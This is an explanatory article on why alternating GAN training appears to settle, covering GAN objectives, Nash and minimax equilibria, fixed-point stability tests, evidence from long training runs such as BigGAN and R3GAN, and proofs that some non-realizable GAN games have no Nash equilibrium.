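# Why alternating training of GANs appears to settle, and whether equilibrium concepts explain it

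## The GAN game and alternating training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a way of training a neural network to produce new samples that resemble a given set of data, most often images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which uses two networks. The generator, G, turns a vector of random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a sample from either the data or the generator and estimates the probability that it is real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two sources apart, while changing the generator so that the discriminator does worse.

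An ordinary network trains by minimizing one fixed loss until it reaches a local minimum. In a GAN, each update to one network changes the other network's loss. Even so, GAN training often seems to settle near one solution, and it is not obvious what kind of solution that is.

### The objectives

The original GAN uses a single number, V, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

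V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E stands for an average, over real samples x in the first term and over noise z in the second. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best discriminator for a fixed generator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is the density of the data at x and q(x) is the density of the generator's samples. Substituting this into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. A generator that always faced its best possible discriminator would therefore be reducing the divergence between its samples and the data.

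*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) extended this to a family of divergences. Its objective is V = E[D(x)] − E[f*(D(G(z)))], where the convex function f determines the divergence and its conjugate f*(t) is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. The discriminator now outputs a score instead of a probability.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses V = E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))] and allows only discriminators whose slope never exceeds 1. With the best such discriminator, V equals the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. This distance changes smoothly as the distributions move. For example, two distributions on parallel lines a distance a apart have Wasserstein distance a, but their Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 however close the lines are, so it gives the generator no direction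 to move in.

All three objectives are zero-sum, meaning that whatever the discriminator gains the generator loses. In practice many people train the generator on a different loss, because early in training D is close to 0 for nearly every generated sample and the term log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. If D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the raw score from the discriminator's last layer, then the slope of log(1 − D) in s has size D, and the slope of log D has size 1 − D. For a sample with D = 0.01, the zero-sum loss gives the generator a gradient in s of size 0.01. If the generator instead maximises log D(G(z)), which is called the non-saturating loss, the gradient has size 0.99.

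Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that with the non-saturating loss, the game is no longer zero-sum and no single V describes it. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that this loss and the original generator loss share a fixed point. That is correct when the generator matches the data and D equals one half everywhere, because both losses then weight all samples equally. Where D varies from sample to sample, the original loss weights a sample by D and the non-saturating loss weights it by 1 − D, so the two generator gradients need not vanish at the same place. Theorems about V therefore need some care when applied to a GAN that uses the non-saturating loss.

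### One round of training

Let θ stand for the generator's parameters and φ for the discriminator's. The generator's learning rate is η, and τ is the learning-rate ratio, the discriminator's learning rate divided by the generator's. A prime marks a new value. In simultaneous training both networks step at once, each using the other's old parameters:

θ′ = θ − η ∇θ V(θ, φ)

φ′ = φ + τη ∇φ V(θ, φ)

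In alternating training the discriminator steps first and the generator then responds to the updated discriminator:

φ′ = φ + τη ∇φ V(θ, φ)

θ′ = θ − η ∇θ V(θ, φ′)

The only difference is the prime on φ in the last line, but it changes whether some games spiral outwards. In real training, each gradient comes from a small random batch of samples, and an optimiser such as Adam usually rescales it.

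The 2014 algorithm was more general, with k discriminator steps before each generator step. These steps were meant to keep the discriminator near its best response while the generator changed slowly. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1 because it required the least computation. Arjovsky and colleagues used k = 5, since a Wasserstein discriminator close to its optimum still gives the generator a useful gradient.

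Taking extra discriminator steps has roughly the same effect as raising τ. According to *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019), simultaneous training with ratio τ and small learning rates behaves much like taking one generator step followed by τ discriminator steps.

Practitioners have never agreed on a training schedule. The 2016 tutorial recommended simultaneous steps, one for each network, and reported that extra discriminator steps usually brought no clear improvement. Kim, Wu and colleagues found in *Deciding When to Switch* (2026) that most GAN algorithms still fix the schedule before training starts. Their method instead runs a statistical test during training and switches networks once the test shows that the current one has made enough progress.

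### Nash equilibria and minimax solutions

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of networks (G*, D*) in which neither can improve its objective while the other stays fixed. In terms of V, for every allowed G and D,

V(G*, D) ≤ V(G*, D*) ≤ V(G, D*)

A local Nash equilibrium requires only that neither network can do better by making a small change to itself. Even so, one may not exist. Jin and colleagues give the example V = sin(x + y), where one player picks x to minimise V and the other picks y to maximise it. If V is below 1, a small change in y raises it, and if V equals 1, a small change in x lowers it, so no point is a local Nash equilibrium.

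The minimax solution is something else. Here the generator moves first, knowing that the discriminator will then give its strongest reply, and it picks whatever leaves it best off. The order matters, and two lines of payoffs are enough to show it. Suppose there are only two possible generators and two possible discriminators, with these values of V:

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0 | 2 |
| G2 | 3 | 1 |

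If the generator commits first, the discriminator replies to G1 with D2, giving V = 2, and to G2 with D1, giving V = 3. The generator therefore picks G1, and V is 2. If the discriminator commits first, D1 leads to V = 0 and D2 leads to V = 1, so it picks D2, and V is 1.

The minimax solution is therefore (G1, D2). It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the generator does better against a fixed D2 by switching to G2. No other cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium either. Starting from (G1, D2), the generator switches to G2, the discriminator switches to D1, the generator returns to G1, the discriminator returns to D2, and the cycle repeats.

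Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies, meaning that each draws its move from a probability distribution. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) applies to GANs. At the equilibrium of the game in the table, the generator plays G1 half the time and the discriminator plays D1 a quarter of the time, for an average V of 1.5. But ordinary training keeps one generator and one discriminator rather than a distribution over several of each.

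Under mild conditions, the order in which the players choose does not matter if V is convex in the generator's choice and concave in the discriminator's. V does not have this property when the players choose neural network parameters. In the wrong order, the discriminator commits first, and the generator's best reply is to send every noise vector to the single point that the discriminator rates most real. The 2016 tutorial suggests this as a possible reason for mode collapse, a common failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. It adds that simultaneous gradient steps do not clearly favour either order.

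Jin and colleagues show that a minimax solution always exists when V is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. A Nash equilibrium may not exist under these conditions, which gives the minimax solution one advantage as a candidate for what training finds.

### When the generator cannot match the data

Whether a GAN has a Nash equilibrium depends heavily on whether the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. The game is realizable if some generator in the allowed class can do this, and non-realizable if none can.

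In the realizable case, where some generator matches the data distribution, that generator and a discriminator that always outputs one half form a Nash equilibrium. No discriminator can do better than guessing, because real and generated samples have the same distribution, and every generator scores the same against a constant discriminator. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves the corresponding result for f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs.

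They also argue that this equilibrium is of little practical interest. The data in a real run is a finite training set, and a generator that reproduced it exactly would have memorised it. Most modern generators cannot do this anyway. A generator is a continuous function of its noise, so to put nearly all its samples on separate training images it would have to change very steeply between them. Techniques such as spectral normalisation prevent this by limiting how fast each layer's output can change. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's runs on images of digits and faces, the estimated divergence never reached zero, which they attribute to the regularised generator.

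In a small example, the data follow a normal distribution N(0, 4), with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator is G(z) = wz + u, where z is standard normal noise and |w| ≤ 1, and the discriminator is a quadratic function. The generator's samples have standard deviation |w|, which is always smaller than that of the data. The generator closest to the data in Wasserstein distance has |w| = 1 and u = 0, which gives the correct mean but half the correct standard deviation.

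In a non-realizable game, the choice of objective matters because the best available generator differs from one divergence to another. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single normal distribution to a mixture of normals, which it cannot match. The best mean was 1.01 under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 1.58 under the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.57 under the Pearson divergence. They then trained a GAN for each divergence, with simultaneous steps and equal learning rates, and the generators reached means of 1.03, 1.56 and 0.62 respectively. Training thus ended close to the divergence-minimising generator, which is also the minimax generator when the discriminator is flexible enough. The comparison does not show whether either network could still have improved against the other.

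### Fixed points and the test for attraction

A Nash equilibrium is a property of the game, but whether training reaches it or stays there also depends on the update rule. One full round of updates is a function F that takes the current parameters (θ, φ) and returns the new ones. A fixed point is a pair that F leaves unchanged. Without constraints, simultaneous and alternating training have the same fixed points, the pairs where both gradients are zero. If the update clips w to a bound such as |w| ≤ 1, a fixed point can also lie on the bound with the gradient still pushing w outwards.

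A fixed point is attracting if training returns to it after any sufficiently small displacement. One round of training turns a small displacement e into approximately Je, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at the fixed point, so after n rounds the displacement is about Jⁿe. If every eigenvalue of J has absolute value below 1, small displacements shrink to zero and the fixed point is attracting. This is a classical theorem, which *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) applies to GAN training. If some eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, training will generally not converge to the point. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the linear test is inconclusive, and Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) note in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that the updates may then converge, diverge or do neither.

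Take V(x, y) = x²/2 + xy − y²/2, with x minimising and y maximising, η = 0.1 and τ = 1. The fixed point is (0, 0), which is also a Nash equilibrium. One alternating round gives

y′ = y + 0.1(x − y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

x′ = x − 0.1(x + y′) = 0.89x − 0.09y

The matrix J has rows (0.89, −0.09) and (0.1, 0.9). Its eigenvalues are a complex pair with absolute value 0.9, so the parameters spiral inwards, and after fifty rounds the disturbance is about half a percent of its original size. Simultaneous training of the same game gives eigenvalues with absolute value 0.906, so it converges slightly more slowly.

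The entries of J contain η and τ, so the same point can attract training at one learning-rate ratio and repel it at another. The test also does not determine whether the point is a Nash equilibrium, and an attracting fixed point need not be one.

### Three meanings of "stabilises"

People who report that a GAN has stabilised may mean only that sample quality has stopped changing. For example, the images look as good at step 200,000 as at step 150,000, or a quality score has levelled off. This is the easiest thing to observe, but it is the weakest evidence about the parameters, which can keep moving without making the samples look any better or worse.

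A stronger observation is that the parameters stay bounded, but bounded parameters can still cycle. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) point out in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that in the game V = xy, gradient descent enters a stable orbit around (0, 0) and never approaches it. This is exact for infinitely small steps. Goodfellow's tutorial described something similar in real GANs, which often seemed to move from generating one kind of sample to another without reaching an equilibrium.

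In the strongest sense, training settles when the parameters converge to an attracting fixed point. Because each gradient comes from a random batch, parameters trained with a constant learning rate usually keep fluctuating close to such a point. Over a short stretch of training, this fluctuation can be hard to distinguish from a slow cycle.

Farnia and Ozdaglar write that alternating training "stabilizes around a certain solution", without specifying which of these they mean. Kim and colleagues, however, still call GAN training notoriously unstable, and the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that alternating gradients can cycle, or converge to points that are not guaranteed to be equilibria. Theory gives no general reason to expect success. The 2014 convergence argument assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every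 step and that updates apply directly to the generator's distribution, while real training takes small steps in the parameters of two neural networks.

Nash equilibrium is the obvious explanation for why training settles, when it does, but it cannot apply to every GAN. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that certain non-realizable games, including the N(0, 4) example, have no Nash equilibrium, so if training settles in one of them, it must be settling to something else. Weaker notions of equilibrium let the discriminator respond when the generator moves. Jin and colleagues had already proposed one, the local minimax point, in 2019, and Farnia and Ozdaglar introduced another, the proximal equilibrium, in the same paper as their proof.

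## What long training runs show

When Farnia and Ozdaglar introduce the proximal equilibrium, they say that alternating training stabilises and argue that letting the discriminator adjust a little fits the stability people observe in practice. They give no measurement of that stability. In the abstract, they write that GANs commonly fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium. Both statements can be true if training settles at something else, as they believe. Their own runs lasted 200,000 generator steps, but they tested only the finished networks, so the runs do not show whether the weights had stopped moving.

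Other researchers have recorded more of what happens during training, mostly by scoring image quality. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a pretrained classifier extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better. The older Inception Score, where higher is better, rises when a classifier can label each image confidently and the images together cover many labels.

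### Late collapse in BigGAN

In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained GANs on labelled ImageNet photographs at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained these models, called BigGAN, with two discriminator steps per generator step. Larger batches and wider networks gave much better images, but training eventually collapsed in the best configurations.

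| Configuration | Parameters (millions) | Steps before collapse | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 256 (earlier baseline) | 81.5 | none in 1,000,000 | 18.65 |
| Batch of 1,024 | 81.5 | none in 1,000,000 | 14.88 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 81.5 | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| Batch of 2,048, wider networks | 173.5 | about 295,000 | 9.54 |
| Batch of 2,048, all modifications | 158.3 | about 165,000 | 8.51 |

In the runs that collapsed, sample quality fell from its peak to its lowest value within a few hundred steps. The FID in the table for these runs comes from a checkpoint saved just before the collapse, so a good score does not imply that the run would have stayed good.

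Brock and colleagues monitored weight, gradient and loss statistics during training, hoping to find one that would predict collapse. The most informative were the largest singular values of each weight matrix. The very largest is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. In a few generator layers, typically the first, it grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. In the discriminator it also grew, with frequent spikes, and jumped at collapse.

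Some of this growth has no effect on the output, because both networks used spectral normalisation, which divides each matrix by its largest singular value and so cancels any scaling of the whole matrix. In the badly behaved layers, however, the ratio between the largest and second-largest singular values also rose, which changes what the layer computes. The generator was therefore still changing during the long stretch when its samples looked good.

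The discriminator's loss also crept towards zero, probably because the discriminator was memorising the training images. It classified more than 98% of them correctly, but only 50–55% of held-out images, which is no better than guessing. Runs on a dataset of 292 million images stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of steps, which fits this explanation, although the paper does not test it directly.

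Collapse could be prevented, but the results got worse. One method was the R1 penalty, which adds the squared slope of the discriminator's output at real images to the discriminator's loss. At the recommended strength of 10, training became stable and the singular values stayed bounded, but the Inception Score fell by 45%. At a strength of 1, the weakest that prevented sudden collapse, the score fell by 20%.

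They also restarted runs from checkpoints saved 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse. Doubling both learning rates at that point caused immediate collapse, although the same rates were usually stable at the start of training. Lowering the generator's learning rate could delay collapse by more than 100,000 steps, but sample quality then stopped improving or slowly declined. A flat quality curve like this may mean only that the generator is taking very small steps.

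### Averaging the generator's weights

BigGAN's scores come from an averaged generator, not from the one that was playing against the discriminator. According to Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, this is standard practice in modern GANs, because the average consistently outperforms the live network. After each training step, the averaged weights move a small way towards the current ones:

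θ_avg′ = β θ_avg + (1 − β) θ

With β = 0.9999, the average covers roughly the last 10,000 steps. It normally has no influence on training.

In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) measured the benefit of averaging in runs of up to 500,000 steps, all with alternating updates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best FID in a run was 16.84 for the live generator and 12.56 for the averaged one. On low-resolution ImageNet, the scores were 24.59 and 21.83.

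Averaging helps in the game V = xy because the players' positions circle (0, 0), and positions on opposite sides cancel. An average over many turns therefore lies close to the centre. Yazıcı and colleagues showed that the exponential average follows a smaller circle and never reaches the centre.

Averaging the generator's weights shrinks a cycle by an amount that depends on the cycle's length relative to the averaging window. If one turn takes P steps and the average has decay β, the averaged circle has a radius of about a/√(a² + (2π/P)²) times the original, where a = −ln β. With β = 0.9999, a cycle of 1,000 steps shrinks to 1.6% of its size, while a cycle of 100,000 steps keeps 85%. Averaging therefore leaves slow drift almost unchanged, but a run that cycles quickly can have an averaged generator that hardly moves. Training will then appear to settle to anyone who looks only at samples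 from the averaged generator.

Averaging the weights cannot make a fixed point attracting. Yazıcı and colleagues proved that, near a local Nash equilibrium, the averaged weights meet the eigenvalue condition for attraction exactly when the unaveraged weights do.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence about what live generators do. On a mixture of 16 normal distributions laid out in a grid, the live generator dropped some of the 16, then recovered them and dropped others. Yazıcı and colleagues also trained on photographs of faces and fed the same two noise vectors to the live and averaged generators every 10,000 steps between steps 50,000 and 200,000. The live generator's images kept their general composition but frequently changed other attributes, while the averaged generator's images changed more slowly and smoothly.

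They also tried averaging the generator's weights equally over every step from a chosen starting point. On CIFAR-10, the averaged generator's FID gradually got worse as the window grew. They attributed this to the weights moving from one region to another, so that the average mixed incompatible generators.

The gap between live and averaged scores is weaker evidence of cycling than the mixture experiment, because averaging also removes the jitter that random batches cause. Jitter alone is a harder explanation to accept for the mixture experiment, where whole parts of the distribution disappeared and came back.

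Nowinowski and Krawiec added a term to the generator's loss that penalises differences between its images and those of its averaged version. On a set of face photographs, this lowered the FID of one established GAN from 3.90 to 3.15 and made the FID curves smoother. Every score they report is again for an averaged generator.

### R3GAN and the return of stable training

More recent work has made collapse much easier to avoid. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a deliberately simple model, R3GAN, around a better-behaved loss. It scores real and generated images in pairs:

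V = E[f(D(x) − D(G(z)))], with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a generated image has to look about as real as the real image it is paired with, not just get past one boundary fixed for all generated images. Huang and colleagues also add the R1 penalty on real images and a matching penalty, R2, on generated ones.

A test of the combination used a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the paired and the ordinary loss, and with the paired loss no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 prevented it. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss. The generator then produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds with the ordinary loss and all of them with the paired loss.

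Huang and colleagues also proved that the paired loss with either penalty converges locally, provided that training starts close enough to a solution where the generator matches the data (the realizable case). The failure of R1 alone shows that a run starting far from such a solution can fail despite a local guarantee.

R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on 256-pixel faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. It scored 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 pixels. Huang and colleagues say they trained these models "until convergence". Their evidence for stability is the generator loss curves, the number of kinds of image covered and the final scores. This evidence supports the claim that quality levelled off at a good value without a collapse, but it does not show that the weights stopped changing.

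### One-step generators in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is now also used to speed up diffusion models, which make an image or video by removing noise over many steps. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes recent video methods that use a discriminator to turn a pretrained diffusion model into a generator that needs only one or a few steps.

In the largest example, which is also one of the shortest, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a generator and discriminator with about 16 billion parameters in total (*Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*). Starting directly from the diffusion model led to collapse, so they first trained the generator to imitate the diffusion model's output in one step, which gave blurry but usable images. They also replaced R1 with a version that needs less compute, which penalises the discriminator for changing its score when a little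 noise is added to a real image. They called this critical for preventing collapse. Even then, image quality started to degrade with further training, so they kept the averaged image generator from after 350 updates. The video stage lasted another 300 updates.

Other systems use similar remedies. *SeedVR2* (2025), a one-step method for restoring damaged video, uses approximate R1 and R2 penalties and trained for thousands of steps without mode collapse. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) starts certain scaling factors in its networks at small values to keep early training stable. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) builds on that design and trains a one-step generator from scratch to an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, so instability no longer rules out very good results.

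Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a different diagnosis in *Adversarial Flow Models*. Their training diverged when they used a standard transformer and an ordinary GAN loss. They argue that the loss depends only on the distribution of the generator's samples, and that infinitely many ways of assigning images to noise vectors give the same distribution. For instance, if the noise is a pair of independent standard normal numbers, rotating every pair by the same angle before it enters the generator changes the image each pair produces but not the distribution of images. The generator can therefore keep drifting without changing its loss.

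The remedy is an extra loss, the average squared distance between G(z) and z, which favours one assignment of inputs to outputs. Its weight decreases during training because it would otherwise pull the generator towards copying its input. In a one-dimensional test, ordinary GANs learned different assignments from different starting weights, while the new method always learned the same one. This shows that training has many possible end points, but not that a generator wanders between them during a single run. With R1 and R2 penalties added, the method reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, or 1.94 with a much deeper network. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) notes that such models still have vanishing gradients, and still depend on gradient penalties, altered discriminator inputs and occasional resets of the discriminator.

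*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) gives the clearest recent picture of a long run. It uses alternating updates to turn a text-to-image diffusion model into a one-step generator. The discriminator processes images with a frozen, pretrained network, whose features are then mixed at random. In a 40,000-step run with the usual design, where the random mixing is drawn once and kept, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse.

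Li and colleagues also tracked the gap between the discriminator's average scores for real and generated images. After the first few thousand steps, this gap stayed large and almost constant even while FID got worse, so the run would have looked settled to anyone watching only the gap.

Li and colleagues suspected that the two networks had adapted to one particular mixing. When they swapped a new random mixing into saved discriminators, the gap fell from about 5 to about 0. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps during training prevented the late decline and improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, whereas two standard remedies for discriminator overfitting barely helped. A stronger form of R1 that penalises each of the discriminator's many outputs separately brought the best FID to 11.03. These scores are the best from checks every 500 steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that redrawing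 improves the balance between the networks but does not make it settle.

### Whether anyone has watched the weights

If training were close to an attracting fixed point, each network's gradient, averaged over all the data, would stay near zero. The distance between the weights at one step and the weights k steps later would also level off as k increased. In a cycle this distance would rise and fall, and under steady drift it would keep growing.

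No published study appears to have followed either quantity through a long alternating run after sample quality had levelled off. The singular values reported for BigGAN come closest. In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2020) measured how far a discriminator's weights moved, but only over a short stretch. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits until it made good images, and found that from then on the discriminator moved away more slowly when both networks trained than when it trained alone. They describe the loss and image quality at that point as "somewhat stable", but say that both would diverge after long training.

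The record therefore supports the weakest of the three meanings of "stabilises": in many runs, sample quality levels off for a long time. Researchers often achieve this with gradient penalties or by stopping before quality declines, and they usually evaluate an averaged generator. There is some support for bounded weights, chiefly from BigGAN with a strong R1 penalty, which kept the singular values under control but made the images much worse. There is no direct evidence that live weights converge to an attracting fixed point, and the changing faces and the grid experiment are evidence against it in the runs where they appeared. Any equilibrium concept offered as an explanation has to account for samples that stay good while the networks may still be changing.

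## Proofs that some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can explain why a GAN settles only if the game has one. An equilibrium always exists if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Otherwise, whether one exists depends on the details of the game, and some standard objectives provably have no equilibrium.

### Why a realizable game always has one

The equilibrium of a realizable game pairs the generator that matches the data with a constant discriminator. V is the same for every generator when the discriminator is constant, so Farnia and Ozdaglar only had to show that no other discriminator does better against the matching generator. When real and generated samples have the same distribution, V in an f-GAN is the average of D(x) − f*(D(x)). The discriminator can choose its score at each x separately, and the best score is f′(1) at every x, so no discriminator does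 better than the constant one. In a Wasserstein GAN, V cannot exceed 0 when the two distributions coincide, and every constant discriminator reaches 0.

This equilibrium is weak, because a generator that produces random static does exactly as well against a constant discriminator as one that matches the data. Moving away would hurt the generator only if the discriminator responded, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium holds the discriminator fixed.

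Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a toy game that has an equilibrium. The data are three points spaced evenly around a circle. The generator also outputs three points, so it can match the data, and the discriminator's score is the average of three narrow bumps that it can centre anywhere. The players take turns making their best possible reply to each other. If the three generated points start in the same place, they stay together for ever (mode collapse) and jump each round from near one data point to near another.

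In a simpler version of the game, the generator has a single point and the discriminator a single bump, which makes the game non-realizable. Wherever the generator puts its point, the discriminator can centre its bump on a data point at least a third of the circle away, which makes V about 1/3. Wherever the discriminator puts its bump, the generator can move its point to the peak, which makes V about −2/3 or less. At a Nash equilibrium, V would have to be at least about 1/3 and at most about −2/3, so the game has none. But nobody trains a GAN like this one, and the example left open whether standard GANs could also lack an equilibrium.

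### The theorem for Gaussian data

Farnia and Ozdaglar showed in 2020 that a GAN game can have no Nash equilibrium. In their setting, the data follow a normal distribution N(0, σ²I) with σ > 1. The generator is linear, G(z) = Wz + u, where z is standard normal noise. The largest singular value of W is at most 1, which imitates spectral normalisation, and the shift u can take any value. The generator's samples therefore have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, so they cannot match the data distribution and the game is non-realizable.

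One objective they treat is that of the second-order Wasserstein GAN, or W2GAN, in which the cost c(x, x′) of moving a sample from x to x′ grows with the square of the distance. The objective is V = E[D(x)] − E[Dᶜ(G(z))], where Dᶜ(y) is the largest value of D(x′) − c(x′, y) over all x′. This is the highest score a sample at y could get by moving, with the cost of each move subtracted from its score. The discriminator must be c-concave, meaning that it is the result of applying this operation to some function.

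| Objective | Allowed discriminators | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-GAN | all functions | t²f″(t) never decreases for t > 0; noise and data have the same dimension | no Nash equilibrium |
| W2GAN | c-concave functions | none | no Nash equilibrium |
| W2GAN | quadratic functions | none | no local Nash equilibrium |
| Wasserstein GAN | slope at most 1 | noise and data are one-dimensional | no Nash equilibrium |

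The condition on f is mild. The original GAN satisfies it because t²f″(t) equals t/(t + 1), which always increases with t. Farnia and Ozdaglar note that every f-GAN in the 2016 paper by Nowozin and colleagues also satisfies it.

In a Nash equilibrium, the discriminator must be the best reply to its generator. To prove that no equilibrium exists, it is therefore enough to show that every generator could do better against its best discriminator. This is always true here because the data are more spread out than the samples. A point far from the centre is much more likely to be real than generated, so the best discriminator gives it a high score, and the generator can improve its own score by shifting the mean of its samples outwards.

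For example, suppose the data follow N(0, 4), the generator produces N(0, 1), and V is the original GAN objective. The best discriminator outputs 1/3 at x = 0 and 0.995 at x = 4. A sample at 0 contributes log(1 − 1/3) = −0.41 to V, while a sample at 4 contributes −5.3. If this discriminator is held fixed, the generator can greatly lower V by moving all its samples near 4, where almost no data lie.

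To turn this into a proof, Farnia and Ozdaglar show that the function applied to generated samples is convex. For an f-GAN that function is f*(D(x)). The log of the density ratio p/q is a convex quadratic in x because σ is greater than 1, and the condition on f keeps f*(D(x)) convex. For a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN the function is D itself. The data density exceeds the generator's everywhere except on one interval, so the best discriminator has slope −1 to the left of that interval, slope 1 to the right and is convex in between. V subtracts the average of this function over generated samples, so V is concave in u and not constant, and therefore has no minimum when u can be any number.

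*Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, the published version, states in its abstract that GAN games may have no Nash equilibria, whereas the earlier abstract said that they may have no local Nash equilibria. The theorem as stated excludes local equilibria only for the W2GAN with a quadratic discriminator.

The theorem covers linear generators and Gaussian data. It shows that a standard GAN objective does not guarantee an equilibrium, but it does not show that any particular image GAN lacks one. The evidence for trained networks comes from tests that freeze one network and keep training the other.

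### The Gaussian example in numbers

The earlier example, with N(0, 4) data and a generator wz + u with |w| ≤ 1, is simple enough to solve by hand as a W2GAN. The cost is ½(x − x′)², and the discriminator is D(x) = ½ax² + bx. The maximum inside Dᶜ is finite when a is below 1, and then

Dᶜ(y) = (y + b)² / (2(1 − a)) − y²/2

The average of x² over the data is 4, and the average of y² over generated samples is w² + u². This gives

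V = 2a − (w² + (u + b)²) / (2(1 − a)) + (w² + u²)/2

For a given generator with w ≠ 0, the discriminator's best reply is b = −u and a = 1 − |w|/2. Substituting this gives V = ½(2 − |w|)² + ½u², which is half the squared distance that the W2GAN measures. The generator minimizes this at |w| = 1 and u = 0. The minimax solution is therefore w = 1, u = 0, a = ½, b = 0, with value ½.

With that discriminator fixed and w = 1, V becomes ½ − ½u². It is ½ at u = 0, 0 at u = 1 and −4 at u = 3, and it decreases without limit as u grows. This decrease is the gain from shifting the mean that the proof describes.

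Capping u at any level still leaves the game without an equilibrium. If the discriminator is held at its best reply to shift u, V is strictly concave in the generator's new shift, and its slope at the old shift is u. The generator can therefore lower V by decreasing its shift slightly if u is positive, increasing it slightly if u is negative, or moving slightly in either direction if u is 0.

The gain also disappears once the discriminator responds. If the generator moves to u = 3 and the discriminator then plays its best reply, V rises to 5, ten times the minimax value. The proximal equilibrium builds on this kind of reply by letting the discriminator respond, subject to a penalty.

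At the minimax solution, the slope of V in u is zero, so a gradient step leaves u unchanged even though V is at a maximum in u instead of a minimum. V also falls as w grows, so the gradient pushes w outwards against its bound. With clipping at |w| = 1, the minimax solution is therefore a fixed point of training but not a Nash equilibrium. Whether it attracts nearby parameters depends on the update rule.

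Comparing the two orders of play also shows that no Nash equilibrium exists. If the discriminator commits first and chooses any a above 0, the generator can push V down without limit. If it chooses a below 0, the generator can hold V below 0. The discriminator's best choice is therefore the constant discriminator, a = b = 0, which gives a value of 0. A Nash equilibrium would require the same value in both orders, but the value is ½ when the generator commits first.

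### Non-realizable games that do have one

Non-realizability alone does not rule out an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar show this by reversing the two bounds, so that σ is below 1 and every singular value of W is at least 1. This makes the samples always more spread out than the data. For the W2GAN and the one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN, the generator closest to the data and its best discriminator form a Nash equilibrium.

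Suppose, for instance, that the data have standard deviation ½ and |w| must be at least 1. The best W2GAN discriminator against w = 1 and u = 0 is −½x², which is highest at the centre. With this discriminator fixed, the generator minimises V = −⅛ + ¼(w² + u²), so w = 1 and u = 0 is still optimal and shifting the mean increases the generator's loss. Spectral normalisation sets no minimum on how much a layer stretches its input, so the theorem's setting is closer to common practice than this example.

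A weaker discriminator can also create an equilibrium. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) considers a non-realizable case in which the discriminator works on a fixed set of features of x. If some generator matches the data on those features, it can form an equilibrium with a discriminator that outputs zero wherever there are real or generated samples. With richer features, there may be no such generator. In the Gaussian example, restricting the discriminator to the linear form D(x) = bx gives V = −bu − ½b², and u = 0 with b = 0 is a Nash equilibrium for any w. The linear discriminator can detect a wrong mean but not a wrong standard deviation. Adding the ½ax² term lets it detect both, and the equilibrium disappears.

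Zhang (2022), in *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, found the same dependence on the discriminator in games where the generator can match the true distribution but V is an average over n samples. The data are random signals of length d whose statistics do not change when the signal is shifted. The generator filters white noise, and V is the squared difference between the average features of real and generated signals.

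If the discriminator measures a signal's power along one direction of its choice, there is almost surely no Nash equilibrium. The generator can only produce shift-independent statistics, and a finite sample never has exactly these, so the discriminator can always find a direction where the generator's power doesn't match the sample's. The generator can then remove the mismatch in that direction and bring V to zero. A game that is realizable in principle can therefore have no equilibrium on the finite training sample.

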